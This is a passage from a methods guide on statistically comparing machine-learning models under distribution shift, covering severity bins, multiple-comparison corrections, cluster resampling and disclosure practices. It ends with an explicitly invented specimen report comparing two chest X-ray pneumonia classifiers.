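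The right test uses the gaps directly. The evaluator can compare the average gap in the mildest and most severe bins, or fit a line to the gap against severity and test whether its slope differs from zero. The slope test has more power when the gap changes steadily, but it can miss a gap that grows and then shrinks.

Whether one method degrades more than another can depend on whether performance is compared in points or ratios. If one method falls from 90 to 45 percent accuracy and another from 60 to 30, the gap between them halves from 30 points to 15, yet both have lost half their accuracy. The evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the scores.

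#### Correcting for many bins

If two methods are equally good and an evaluator tests five independent bins at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.01 for five bins. Holm's method gives the same protection and always rejects at least as many hypotheses as Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6, only the first gap is significant under Bonferroni, while the first two are significant under Holm.

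A correction for multiple comparisons should count every comparison the evaluator made. Five methods form ten pairs, and testing each pair in five bins makes 50 tests. To avoid relying on so many tests, the evaluator can name a single main test, such as whether the gap changes with severity, and treat the separate bins as descriptive. Another option is to start with an overall test. Brandt and colleagues used the Friedman test, which ranks the models on each dataset and tests whether their average ranks differ by more than chance. The ranks differed significantly for average error and the ratio (p < 0.001 for both), but not for crossing severity (p = 0.19), so the evidence that some models collapse earlier than others is weak.

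#### Resampling whole days

When many examples come from the same few days, a formula gives the equivalent number of independent ones. If each day supplies m examples and the correlation between two results from the same day is r, then n examples are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. With 5,000 examples from five days and a correlation of only 0.01, the equivalent is about 455. At 80 percent accuracy, the standard error is 1.9 points instead of 0.6.

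Resampling whole groups allows for this without an estimate of r:

1. Draw days at random with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data.
2. Keep every example from each drawn day, with the results of both methods.
3. Recalculate each bin's scores, the gap between the methods and the change in the gap.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95 percent of the results.

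The choice of which groups to resample can change the conclusion. When Bishi and colleagues resampled road sensors, the weekend ranking never changed, but when they resampled days, τ ranged from 0.20 to 0.47. With few groups, these intervals tend to be too narrow, and repeating the resampling more times does not correct this.

Results also vary by chance between training runs. Bishi and colleagues trained Graph WaveNet three times on weekday data, and its weekend error averaged 24.7 with a standard deviation of 1.8 between runs. TimesFM's error was 23.8, so a single run of Graph WaveNet could have reversed their order. Navarro and colleagues trained each model once per benchmark and attributed all differences to the shift, but some could come from training. Training each model several times would separate the effect of the shift from this variation.

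### What published studies disclose

Studies that set severity usually describe the levels well, but differ more in what they report about uncertainty. The table covers four studies that report results by level or bin.

| Study | Levels or edges | Data per level | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dünkel and colleagues | Generator settings | 32,028 pictures | Ranges of one standard error for the rankings |
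| Brandt and colleagues | A formula for each fault | Size of each test set | Tests across datasets, but no intervals in the main tables |
| Zlotnikov and colleagues | Edges of five equal-count bins | About 7,267 objects | Limits on interval width, from an assumed spread |
| Amoukou and colleagues | Edges of four harm bins | Absent from the main table | Absent from the main table |

The missing counts in the last row matter because a bin's average could come from five shifts or a hundred. Zlotnikov and colleagues sorted unaltered photographs by how often the object and the scene occur together, and reported each bin's edges and the number of objects in it. Readers can therefore tell which photographs each score covers.

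Bishi and colleagues disclose more about their planning than most researchers do. They registered five predictions on 8 June 2026, amended one on 4 July, and published every outcome. One prediction partly held, two were false, and two went untested. They give no noise floor for their three severity measures, but it was probably small compared with the differences between shifts because they took so many readings.

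### A specimen report

The well-established conventions are mainly for images with set severity. Researchers report clean accuracy, average performance over equally weighted severity levels and often mCE with AlexNet as the reference, and they use a logit fit for effective robustness. The studies above share no convention for estimated severity. Reporting the noise floor, the date of the bin edges, intervals from whole groups and a second measure is a recommendation, based on the errors that each exposes.

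The following invented report includes all of these. It compares two models, C and D, that look for pneumonia on chest X-rays.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference sample | 10,000 X-rays from five clinics that supplied no training or test images |
| Batches | 60 other clinics, one batch each, with pneumonia in half the images |
| Batch size | 200 labelled X-rays for accuracy and 400 different ones for severity |
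| Severity measure | Unbiased MMD² on features from a frozen encoder unrelated to C and D, with a fixed kernel width |
| Noise floor | Average 0.000 and 95th percentile 0.004, from 1,000 unshifted batches of 400 |
| Bin edges | 0.004, 0.020 and 0.060, fixed on 2 March from pilot severity scores; first accuracy results on 9 March |
| Training | Three runs per model, with scores averaged |
| Intervals | 95 percent, from 10,000 resamples of whole clinics |
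| Main test | Change in the gap between C and D from the lowest bin to the highest |
| Expected use | 60, 30, 8 and 2 percent from lowest bin to highest, based on last year's X-rays |

The results give accuracy in percent, with intervals in brackets.

| Severity (MMD²) | Clinics | Labelled X-rays | C | D | C minus D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.004 | 20 | 4,000 | 91 (90 to 92) | 88 (87 to 89) | +3 (2 to 4) |
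| 0.004 to 0.020 | 20 | 4,000 | 89 (88 to 90) | 87 (86 to 88) | +2 (1 to 3) |
| 0.020 to 0.060 | 12 | 2,400 | 84 (81 to 87) | 85 (83 to 87) | −1 (−3 to 1) |
| Above 0.060 | 8 | 1,600 | 66 (59 to 72) | 78 (74 to 82) | −12 (−17 to −7) |

From the lowest severity bin to the highest, C's accuracy falls by 25 points and D's by 10, which are losses of 27 and 11 percent relative to their accuracy in the lowest bin. The gap between them therefore shifts by 15 points in D's favour, with an interval of 10 to 20. When the bins are weighted by expected use, C's average accuracy is 89.3 percent and D's is 87.3 percent.

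The second measure is the Wasserstein-1 distance, averaged over the features of a different encoder. The evaluator uses it to sort the same clinics into bins of the same sizes. Six of the eight most severe clinics stay in the top bin, and the gaps from lowest to highest become +3, +2, −2 and −10, so the main finding still holds.

The report should also state its weak points. Each clinic appears in only one bin, so the clinics with the most severe shift may differ from the others in ways besides their images, such as having sicker patients. With only eight clinics to resample, the intervals in the last row are probably somewhat too narrow.

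Because the report gives accuracy for each bin separately, readers can weight the results to match their own data. A charity that expects 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of its X-rays to fall in the four bins would get 78.5 percent accuracy from C and 82.9 percent from D, so it should choose D, even though the original hospital group would reject it.
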